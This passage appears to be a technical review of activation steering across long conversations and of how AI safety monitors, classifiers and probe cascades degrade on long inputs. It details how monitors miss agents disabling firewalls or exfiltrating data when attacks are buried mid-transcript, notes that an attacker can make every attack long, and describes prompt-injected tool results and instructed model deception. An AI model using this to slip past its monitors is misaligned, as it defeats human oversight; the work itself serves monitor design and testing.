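A probe only reads the model's activations, so a wrong score at one token doesn't affect the next, but a steering vector changes the activations, which affects the rest of the answer. Side effects that hardly matter in one reply can therefore grow over a conversation. In one test, a standard steering method left most replies garbled or repetitive by the 20th turn. But in another, steering worked as well at the 50th paragraph as at the first.

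### Choosing the strength on single replies

A developer usually adds the steering vector at one layer and for every token the model writes. The same strength *β* can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activations differ greatly in length. Researchers therefore often make the strength relative:

*a′ = a + β‖a‖u*

Here *u* is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and *‖a‖* is the length of the activation. At *β* = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation.

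A larger *β* usually makes the trait stronger but the text worse, so developers look for a compromise, usually by testing single replies. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the settings that scored best on the first reply. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, looked for the strongest expression of the trait that kept at least 90% of the model's normal coherence.

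Choosing a steering strength by testing single replies resembles setting an alarm threshold on short prompts. Suppose a steering strength gives each reply a 5% chance of falling into a repetitive loop, and a conversation never recovers from a loop. After 20 replies, only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of conversations are free of loops.

### How altered activations reach later tokens

As a language model writes, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in an attention cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole context for each new token. The model compares the new token with the stored keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines their values using those weights.

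If a developer steers at layer 21, every layer above it computes its keys and values from altered activations. These stay in the cache, and all later tokens attend to them. After 20 replies of 300 tokens each, the cache holds keys and values for up to 6,000 altered tokens. The steering vector therefore affects the last reply both directly and through everything the model wrote before.

Steering also affects later replies through the text of earlier ones. A model tends to continue in the style of its context, so a repetitive reply makes further repetition more likely. Clearing the cache and recomputing it without steering would help only with effects carried by the cache, so effects carried by the text need a different remedy.

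### Twenty turns about islands, textures and mathematics

Xenos and colleagues tested several methods on Qwen3-8B in conversations of 20 turns. Each method was meant to make the model bring up one of five subjects, such as islands or mathematical operations, whatever the user asked about. Conversations started from one of six opening prompts per subject and continued with a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only in light of the earlier replies. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the subject and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

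| Method | On the subject | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the difference-of-means vector, replies kept mentioning islands or mathematics about as often as before, but the text around those mentions broke down into repetition loops. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but mentioned the subject less and less. A developer who measured only whether replies were on the subject would have concluded that only the steering was stable.

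Xenos and colleagues attribute the breakdown to altered activations that stay in the cache. Their test does not separate this from the effect of repetitive text in the context, which could keep a loop going by itself. With the difference-of-means vector, only 65% of replies were fluent even in the first three turns, so fluency had little room to fall further.

The authors' own method steers every token too, using the same code to add its vector, so the difference lies in the vector and its strength. An ordinary difference of means can pick up whatever else distinguishes the two sets of examples, such as their topic or writing style, and then adds that to every token as well. To reduce this, the method starts from the difference between the average activation for the target subject, *μₜ*, and the average over all subjects, *μ_G*. It then keeps only part of that difference:

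*v = P(μₜ − μ_G)*

*P* is a projection that keeps the directions along which the target's examples vary strongly and those of other subjects, on average, do not.

A separate experiment on single replies supports this explanation. The researchers skewed the training examples so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. The steering score then fell by 46% without the projection and by 12% with it. Without the projection, the vector pointed largely towards the unwanted topic, with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.07 with the projection. A vector that contains less of the unwanted topic plausibly does less damage per token, so less damage builds up over a conversation, though the conversations did not test this directly.

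The margin over the system prompt is less certain than the collapse of the standard method. Each figure in the table is based on 90 replies, three from each of 30 conversations, so the final 80% and 71% represent about 72 and 64 replies, on only five subjects. The fluency requirement was also lenient, since a score of 1 allows noticeable errors. After the first turn, the judge no longer rated whether a reply answered the user's question, so a fluent paragraph about islands that ignored the question would have counted as a success.

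### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion under system prompts that called for the opposite. In the honesty test, the model plays an assistant that made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and is instructed to deflect questions about it. A second copy of the model plays the user and asks about a different aspect of the failure in each of five turns. In the compassion test, a distressed user seeks support for ten turns from an assistant instructed to be dismissive.

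The researchers compared three ways of using the same direction *u*. The first adds a fixed vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose score, *u · a*, falls below a boundary between typical honest and dishonest activations. The second method moves these tokens to a target score typical of honest answers. The third reflects them across the boundary, so tokens further below it move further. The table shows invented scores with a boundary of 0, a target of 3 and a fixed addition of 3.

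| Token's original score | Fixed addition | Move to target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The third token was already clearly honest, and the fixed addition pushes its score to 7, which may be outside the range the model normally produces. In a conversation where most of the model's replies are already honest, this happens to most tokens.

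All three methods restored honesty and compassion throughout the conversations, but they differed in how much the model repeated itself. Herbster and colleagues counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both measures rise as any conversation grows, because there is more earlier text to match, so the researchers compared them with unsteered conversations. The fixed addition caused the most repetition and reflection the least. In the honesty test, the model steered with reflection repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt. In the longer compassion test, the fixed addition also made replies less coherent over the ten turns, while the selective methods did not.

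The direction was the same in each case, so this is good evidence that leaving suitable tokens alone reduces the damage. It doesn't show whether the number of altered tokens or the size of the changes matters more, since the selective methods differ from the fixed addition in both. The selective methods can also cause damage if the boundary is in the wrong place. On Llama, activations for neutral prompts fell around or below the honesty boundary, so moving tokens to the target score altered those activations too and lowered the model's performance on general benchmarks.

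*DIAL* (2026) takes selective steering further by training a small network to choose a new direction *u* and threshold *τ* for every token, based on a written instruction, the current activation and the 16 most recent altered ones. The basic change is

*a′ = a + max(0, τ − u · a)u*

so an activation already beyond the threshold stays as it is. A second step can shrink the result back towards its original length. The user sets a level of adherence, which raises or lowers the threshold.

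The network was trained only on single replies, but *DIAL* also reports an advantage over prompting in multi-turn conversations. The explanation is that an instruction given once loses influence as the conversation grows, while steering acts on each new token. This fits the decline in the system prompt's effect in Xenos and colleagues' test. In training, the model wrote its own replies under steering, so the network learned to work with altered activations from earlier in the same reply. It was never trained on contexts full of previous steered replies, so a long conversation is a distribution shift for it, much as a long prompt is for a probe trained on short ones.

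### Steering only at paragraph breaks

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) altered far fewer tokens. It aimed to shorten the written reasoning of Qwen3 models on maths problems, where they often check an answer many times. The vector moves the model away from opening a new paragraph with doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and towards continuing the solution. It acts only on the token that ends each paragraph, about 3% to 5% of all tokens.

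Vitenko found the direction using two models, one that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs an activation from a description. At points just before the model being steered expressed doubt, Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko then took the difference between the activations reconstructed from the edited and original descriptions, and averaged it over many such points to get the steering vector.

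A test of whether the effect lasts used an early version of this vector and 120 questions, most of them from a collection of school-level problems. It compared steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered by a random vector of the same length. The table shows the share of paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt.

| Paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
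| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade, and the text showed no sign of the loops that Xenos and colleagues observed. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. Weak steering can't explain the absence of loops, because the added vector had the same norm as the activation.

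Vitenko also measured the effect of the cache directly. He took 789 steered answers to hard questions, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice, once with steering and once without. The text was the same both times, so any difference in token probabilities had to come from the altered activations. For tokens right after a steered paragraph break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could reach only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and the probability changed by less than 20% for 99.1% of them.

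The replay is the clearest evidence about the cache in any of these studies. It shows that altered activations can remain in the cache with almost no effect when they are rare, but it provides little evidence about a cache in which nearly every token of the model's replies is altered. If a model spread its attention evenly over its own text, altered tokens would receive only 3% to 5% of that attention in Vitenko's setting, but all of it in Xenos and colleagues'.

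The row of zeros should also be read with some caution. Steering made answers much shorter, so fewer reached a 50th paragraph. The count covers only English expressions of doubt, and on competition problems the smallest model switched to Chinese in 37% of its steered answers. Switching was probably less of a problem in the 50-paragraph test, where most questions were easy.

Removing doubt also reduced accuracy. On a full test set of 1,319 school-level problems, the final version of the vector cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, where checking an answer is more likely to reveal a real mistake, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model. A vector can therefore have a stable effect on what it targets and still make the model worse at its task.

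### What separates the stable cases from the unstable ones

How often the vector is applied probably explains part of the difference between these results. The method that altered every token did worst in Herbster and colleagues' conversations, and Vitenko's method, which altered the fewest tokens, barely changed the cache. But Xenos and colleagues' method also altered every token, and 83% of its replies were still fluent at the end. The most direct test would apply one vector at one strength to every token in some conversations and only at paragraph breaks in others.

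The vector's direction also matters. Vitenko reversed his vector so that it encouraged doubt, and applied it on the same sparse schedule. At full strength, 55% of answers ran until they reached the token limit, compared with 0.75% without steering, and accuracy fell by 5 points. One likely reason is that each expression of doubt starts another paragraph, whose end triggers the vector again. The original direction shortens the answer, so the vector has fewer places to act.

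Forcing a subject into every reply is also less natural than skipping a check. An answer about cooking that keeps returning to islands gets stranger with each turn, while a solution that skips a check and moves on to the next step still looks like ordinary mathematics. Some of the breakdown in Xenos and colleagues' test may therefore come from the task rather than from steering. But the text stayed fluent throughout when the same subjects were requested in the system prompt, so the task alone does not force a model into loops.

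Differences in scoring explain another part of the disagreement. If a judge checks only whether the trait is present, all of these methods appear to work about as well at the end as at the beginning. The failures are in fluency, repetition and accuracy. Repetition across turns is especially easy to miss, because a judge that reads one reply at a time can rate a reply as coherent even if it is nearly identical to the previous one.

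### When the same vector has a different effect

Steering can also go wrong in a long conversation without a build-up of altered activations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answers a yes/no question, so that steering along it should make "yes" more likely. It did so when there was no earlier text, but after the role-play about chakras, it made "no" more likely. Gemma had not written that conversation under steering, so accumulated changes to its activations are an unlikely cause.

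After the conversation about consciousness, by contrast, the vector had about the same effect as before. A developer who tested it only in that conversation would have missed the reversal in the other conversation. The direction used in this experiment comes from the token before the answer, while the truth direction that reversed in the same conversations comes from the answer itself. The steering result therefore shows that an intervention can backfire in a new context, but not that the truth direction controls what Gemma says.

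Steering vectors behave inconsistently even on short prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. They also found that some behaviours barely respond to steering, and that vectors often generalise poorly when the prompt changes. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated the reasons by testing Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

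Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliable a steering vector would be. The first is how closely the examples agree. Each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.97 with it. If they give (2, 4) and (2, −4), the average is the same but the cosine is only 0.45, so the vector describes neither pair well. The second property is how clearly the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the vector.

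Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Both properties are easy to check before using a vector, but they describe only the training examples. A vector could therefore pass both checks on short questions and still reverse after a conversation like the one about chakras.

### Honesty, compassion and refusal

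Developers who want to use steering as a safety measure care about whether it keeps a model honest or keeps it refusing dangerous requests. The most relevant evidence comes from Herbster and colleagues' conversations, which are encouraging for honesty over five turns and compassion over ten. However, the dishonesty in those conversations came from an explicit instruction, and the training examples for the honesty vector used the same kind of instruction.

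The same researchers also tried the vector in less similar settings. One was a version of the party game Among Us, in which hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew over many exchanges. When only the impostors were steered towards honesty, the crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. This suggests the effect survives longer interactions in which lying helps an agent win. But the share of wins is an indirect measure of honesty, because impostors who played worse for any other reason would also lose more often.

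The vector, which came from the original Llama model, also worked on a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. On MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, steering with the target method raised the copy's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, compared with 56.3% for the original model without steering. The direction therefore remained useful after this change in the weights. However, these were not long conversations, and the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found happened without any change to the weights.

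The evidence on refusal is thinner still. Herbster and colleagues leave it to future work, and neither Xenos and colleagues' conversations nor Vitenko's maths problems involve harmful requests. Steering that works for honesty may not work for refusal. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Joad and colleagues that found clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal, so one vector may not cover them all. A test of refusal would also need many harmless requests late in the conversation, because a vector that pushes every token towards refusing could keep blocking dangerous requests while also making the model refuse harmless ones.

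## Whether monitors that read text hold up better, and what combining them achieves

Like probes, text monitors miss more harm in long inputs than in short ones. The best text monitors decline much less than a mean-pooled probe does, but some small ones fail almost as badly as the probe. A developer can combine the two kinds by using a probe to screen every input and sending only uncertain cases to a language model. This saves most of the compute needed to run the language model on every input, but it doesn't help when the probe confidently classifies a long attack as safe.

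### Dangerous actions in long coding sessions

In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. One test used transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. A miss rate can rise 30-fold only if it starts at 3.3% or less, so the model with the largest increase was not necessarily the worst on long transcripts.

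In a second test, the researchers hid an obvious attack in a real coding session by extending one of the agent's commands so that it also sent the user's data to an outside address, or downloaded and ran a script. All three models caught fewer of these attacks in long sessions than in short ones, and attacks in the middle were the hardest to catch. Position also mattered in the firewall test. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without reasoning first. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

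The models could recognise an obvious attack if the transcript stopped right after it, which suggests two remedies. A developer can run the monitor repeatedly during a session, so that it checks each action soon after it happens. The developer can also follow every tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. Reminders helped with the obvious attacks but not with firewall transcripts that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-4.1, on transcripts with inserted attacks helped a lot on similar attacks but did not clearly improve results on the firewall test.

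The monitors answered only yes or no, and the researchers adjusted each prompt until the false positive rate on clean transcripts was below 2%. The results therefore can't show whether the models became worse at recognizing attacks or just less likely to answer yes. In the second case, a prompt that encourages yes answers might catch some of the missed attacks but also produce more false alarms.

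Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence either way. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as text monitors, but their results on agent runs of a few dozen steps are weak evidence of how the same monitors would perform after 800,000 tokens.

### Why safety classifiers overlook a short harmful passage

Safety classifiers are a kind of text monitor that takes less compute to run. They are usually small language models fine-tuned to label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 of them, two at two levels of strictness, on short labelled texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

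The share of harmful texts that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless texts that they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows the share of harmful texts that five of the classifiers caught.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
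| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on the shortest inputs but caught almost nothing on the longest. Part of this drop came from formatting failures, because about 40% of its answers on the longest inputs were unreadable and the researchers counted them as wrong.

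Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. The share caught then fell from 85% to 68%, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the space. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss comes from the shrinking proportion of harmful text.

The mechanism resembles the dilution in an attention probe. A text monitor is itself a language model, so it relies on attention to combine information from its input, just as the monitored model does. A classifier produces its output at the last token of its prompt, which divides its attention among all the tokens before it. In the six classifiers that the researchers examined internally, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the input grew, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for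 "safe". When the researchers hid the surrounding text from the classifiers, detection on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

### Repairs that need no new training

Chen and colleagues' first fix splits the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the classifier on each, and flags the whole input if the classifier flags any segment. This works like taking the maximum over windows of token scores.

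The second repair changes the classifier's attention. Each layer has many attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give earlier tokens. The researchers found a small set of heads that gave more weight to the harmful passage at every length. They sharpened these heads by dividing their attention scores by a number below 1 before converting the scores to weights. If a harmful token scores 2 points more than a harmless one, it gets exp(2), or about 7, times the weight. Dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles the gap to 4 and raises the ratio to about 55.

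The researchers chose the settings for both repairs according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. Segmenting raised scores by an average of 22 points across six classifiers and five sets of tests, and sharpening raised them by 13. Some tests measured the share of attacks caught, and others measured F1, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct. On the main test at 32,768 words, segmenting raised the average F1 from 40 to 79. It barely helped PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were already fairly robust.

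Segmenting probably causes more false alarms in practice than these results suggest. An input of 32,768 words contains 128 segments of 256 words. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 72% of harmless inputs of that length will raise at least one. The Wikipedia passages were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the researchers had removed every passage that any of several classifiers from the same list considered unsafe. More than half of the test inputs were harmful, so false alarms lowered F1 far less than they would have in ordinary traffic. Segmenting still raised F1 by 24 points when real conversations replaced the Wikipedia text, and by 12 points with computer code.

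A monitor that reads segments separately also can't detect harm that is only apparent when two distant passages are read together. Sharpening keeps the input whole and takes little more compute than running the classifier once, so it may be worth using despite its smaller gains.

### Monitors that look equally good on short inputs

Kramár and colleagues used three Gemini 2.5 models as text monitors, instructing each to classify the same cyberattack prompts. The monitors differed sharply on long prompts.

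| Text monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

Flash and Pro did no worse on prompts of about 900,000 tokens than on short ones. Flash Lite, the smallest model, missed more than half of the long attacks, although it had looked better than Pro on short ones.

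Two differences between the tests probably help explain why Flash and Pro succeeded while the newer models failed in the coding sessions. The Gemini attacks were plain requests for help, whereas the firewall transcripts required a monitor to judge an agent's action. The Gemini team also never put the requests deep in the middle of the code. Chen and colleagues' classifiers caught fewer harmful passages in the middle of prompts than at the edges, with a difference of 31 percentage points for prompts of 16,384 words.

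Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar split between models at much shorter lengths. The monitors had to detect when an online service gave one customer another customer's data. A single transcript can't reveal such a leak if the wrong address looks as plausible as the right one. Xu therefore gave each monitor two runs of the same request, in which the other customer's data differed, and told it to raise an alarm if the answers differed too.

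As the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, losing up to 39 points of balanced accuracy. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, so it described none of them well. Short-session scores did not predict which two would fail.

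Only two of the seven older models failed, so Xu could hardly have identified a reliable predictor of failure. The transcripts were also artificial, and the task was simply to compare two values. But that simplicity makes the result more worrying, because the two monitors could clearly do the task and failed only when more text surrounded it.

Like probes, text monitors may need long training examples. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports that training a monitor on windows of one or two agent actions improved its judgment of short windows but not of longer ones. Training on windows of up to eight actions fixed this, but only for the lengths included in the training data. The attention probes for Gemini showed much the same pattern.

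### When long transcripts make a monitor too suspicious

A text monitor can also fail by rating everything as suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays back her friends, and extended them to more than 50,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, for example, the agent paid the wrong person or split a forbidden payment into smaller ones. Seven Claude models, the newest from the 4.5 family, rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

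In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, the standard monitor rated harmless versions at least as suspicious as harmful ones. Above 50,000 tokens, the average ratings of the two versions were almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a new threshold would not help.

Yang and colleagues' remedy splits the work between two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and lists relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive money and who did. The second reads only the list and rates it. This restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. But the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, while the standard monitor was only told to look for concerning behaviour in general. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the monitor what to look for, which a developer can't always do.

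The contrast with the coding sessions shows why simply making a monitor more or less suspicious is an unsafe way to correct for length. Martin and Roger's monitors became too lenient and Yang and colleagues' became too strict, although both teams used general-purpose Claude models.

### Late alarms and the cost of rereading

Even a text monitor that classifies whole transcripts well may raise its alarm at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts, many of which contain one of two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful project into requests that look harmless. In the other, the agent follows a malicious instruction contained in a tool's result.

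Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 on the split projects and 0.99 on the malicious instructions. Pramod and colleagues then counted a monitor's first alarm as successful only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. An earlier alarm stops an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a later one comes too late to prevent the harm. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on the split projects.

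Checking after every step could raise alarms sooner, but it takes much more computation if the monitor rereads everything each time. If an agent takes 100 steps of 5,000 tokens each, reading the finished transcript once means processing 500,000 tokens. Reading the transcript so far after each step means processing 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 25 million tokens, unless the monitor can reuse its earlier computation. This extra computation is the main reason to use a probe to select which cases a text monitor reads.

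### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every case and a more expensive one on some of them. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it raises an alarm.
- If the score is between them, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

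For example, with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, a prompt that scores −2 passes, one that scores 3 raises an alarm, and one that scores 0.1 goes to the language model. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost. The two thresholds need not be equally far from the probe's usual threshold. If false alarms matter most, the developer can raise the upper threshold further, so that the language model checks more of the prompts the probe would have flagged.

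The Gemini team found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly 2% of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to read, sending 8% of them would cost about 8% as much as sending them all, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short.

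Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. Flash is more accurate than the probe on cases where the probe is uncertain, but it sometimes replaces the probe's correct answers with wrong ones. Pro cost more than Flash and gave worse results at every level of spending.

The cascades' confidence intervals are wide, and most of them overlap. The researchers also drew their conclusions after trying many thresholds on the test data, though they consider this harmless because they varied so few quantities. The cost saving is much too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy over Flash alone is uncertain.

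### When the probe is confidently wrong

A cascade relies on the probe giving intermediate scores when it is likely to be wrong. Dilution can instead push a harmful request's score well into the harmless range. In the earlier worked example, the same harmful request had a mean score of +0.2 in a short prompt and about −1.0 in a very long one. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the cascade sends the short prompt to the language model. The long prompt gets almost exactly the same score as a harmless one, so it passes without that check.

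To see how this affects the whole cascade, suppose the upper threshold is the probe's usual one, so that the language model reads only cases that the probe alone would have passed. Let *M* be the probe's miss rate, *f* the share of its missed attacks that score above the lower threshold, and *m* the language model's miss rate on the cases it reads. Then

*miss rate of the cascade = M(1 − f) + M · f · m*

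The first term is a minimum that no language model can lower, because those attacks never reach it. The table applies the formula to the miss rates of three Gemini probes, with Flash as the second stage. The values of *f* are invented, and the calculation assumes that Flash misses the same share of the attacks that reach it as of all attacks of that length.

| Probe and prompts | Probe alone | *f* = 80% | *f* = 50% | *f* = 10% |
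|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, short | 10.0% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Attention, long | 87.9% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| Mean, long | 99.1% | 24.6% | 52.6% | 89.8% |
| Selected, long | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

A high *f* is plausible for short prompts, because many missed attacks score just below the alarm threshold, but dilution may bring *f* close to zero for long ones. If *f* is 80% for short attacks and 10% for long ones, the cascade with the attention probe misses 2.7% of short attacks and 79.6% of long ones. When one attack in ten is long, the overall miss rate is 10.4%, and long attacks account for about three-quarters of the misses. An attacker who discovers the weakness can make every attack long.

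The Gemini team reported a weighted error for its cascades that combines many kinds of prompt, so it can't be used to detect this type of failure. The probe the team selected is much less vulnerable to it.

If Flash reads every prompt that the probe flags and makes the final decision, the probe's false alarms matter less than its misses. This changes which probe is best for the first stage. The linear probe with a moving average looked poor on its own because it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, but it missed only 1.73% of long attacks. If its errors and Flash's are independent, the pair misses about 7.7% of long attacks and flags about 0.1% of long harmless prompts. With the attention probe, which raised no false alarms on long prompts, the pair misses about 88.6% of long attacks.

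The drawback is that Flash has to read more than an eighth of the long harmless prompts. Sending every long prompt to Flash would avoid the probe's misses altogether, but it could use up most of the savings. If 1% of prompts have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000, the long ones contain about 90% of the text.

### Predicting when a second opinion will help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, show that a probe can also make confident mistakes on short texts. In one example, a user asks how to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to puncture a tyre. The probe confidently rated this conversation as low-stakes. When the researchers ranked 128 cases by the probe's uncertainty, the conversation came 100th, so a cascade that could send only 20% of cases to the language model would not have sent this one.

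Their solution is a second probe that predicts how much the language model would improve the result. For each training example, its target is

*value = (language model's probability for the correct label) − (first probe's probability for the correct label)*

If the language model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the first probe gives it 0.05, the value is +0.90 and the case is worth sending. If both give it 0.5, the value is 0, even though the first probe is uncertain. The second probe has to predict this value from the activations, because nobody knows the correct label when the monitor is in use.

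Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' data sets, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the second stage. When the cascade could send up to 35% of cases to that model, choosing them by predicted value instead of uncertainty raised the AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. Part of this advantage may come from the training data, because the first probe was trained only on artificial examples, while the second probe was trained on examples from the same four data sets as the test cases.

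The second probe might not prevent a cascade from failing on very long prompts. In the main experiments, it used attention pooling on the same layer as the first probe, so harmless text could dilute its signal too. To learn that long prompts need a second check, it would also need training on long prompts where the first probe had failed. A developer with such examples can use them to fix the first probe directly.

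## How to test a monitor for long tasks

Running a monitor on real agent episodes can show that it fails, but rarely why, because real tasks are longer, harder and have more steps than the calibration prompts, all at once. To find the cause, a developer can start with short cases that the monitor handles well and change one thing at a time: first the length of the input, then the position of the harmful part, how hard that part is to recognise, and the number of steps.

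### Freezing the monitor first

Before the test, the developer should settle everything that affects whether the monitor raises an alarm, including the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and any question added to the transcript. The developer should also decide whether to count errors per step or per episode. If these choices depend on the test results, the measured error rates will probably be lower than the error rates in use.

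*The Entanglement Wall* kept its probes and thresholds unchanged on new prompts and defined failure in advance. One condition for failure was an AUROC drop of more than 0.10, even at the favourable end of the margin of error.

Measuring again with a new threshold then shows how much of the error comes from the threshold alone. The cases used to set the new threshold can't also be used to test it. *The Entanglement Wall* divided its pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into five groups, set the threshold on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. It kept both prompts of a pair in the same group. For agents, all steps of an episode should likewise stay in one group, and preferably all episodes of the same scenario.

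The developer should report error rates as well as the AUROC, because one can improve while the other gets worse. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested whether adding a short instruction after the user's prompt helps probes detect malicious requests. In one version, the instruction asked the model to classify the prompt as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version raised the average AUROC by 0.036, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 8.4 percentage points.

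### One test with invented numbers

Suppose a monitor is meant to raise an alarm when a coding agent sends customer data to an outside address. The developer has calibrated it on transcripts of about 2,000 tokens, each with one action, so that 1% of harmless transcripts raise an alarm. For the test, the developer writes 400 new pairs of transcripts. In each pair, the agent copies the same customer file to an outside address in the harmful version and to a local folder in the harmless one.

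The developer then runs these pairs under five conditions:

- **Short:** the transcripts as written.
- **Long:** 200,000 tokens of harmless work come before the action.
- **Middle:** the same harmless work surrounds the action, half before it and half after.
- **Harder:** the transcripts are short again, but the agent sends the file to an outside address in both versions. The user has approved the address in the harmless version and a very similar one in the harmful version.
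- **Many steps:** the transcript still has 2,000 tokens but contains 100 one-line actions, at most one of them harmful. The monitor scores each action separately.

The last column of the results table gives the miss rate after the developer resets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless transcripts in that condition raise an alarm.

| Condition | AUROC | Harmful cases missed | Harmless transcripts flagged | Missed with a new threshold |
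|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.998 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Long | 0.998 | 43% | 0% | 5% |
| Middle | 0.96 | 91% | 0% | 43% |
| Harder | 0.76 | 43% | 20% | 91% |
| Many steps | 0.998 per action | 5% | 63% | 39% |

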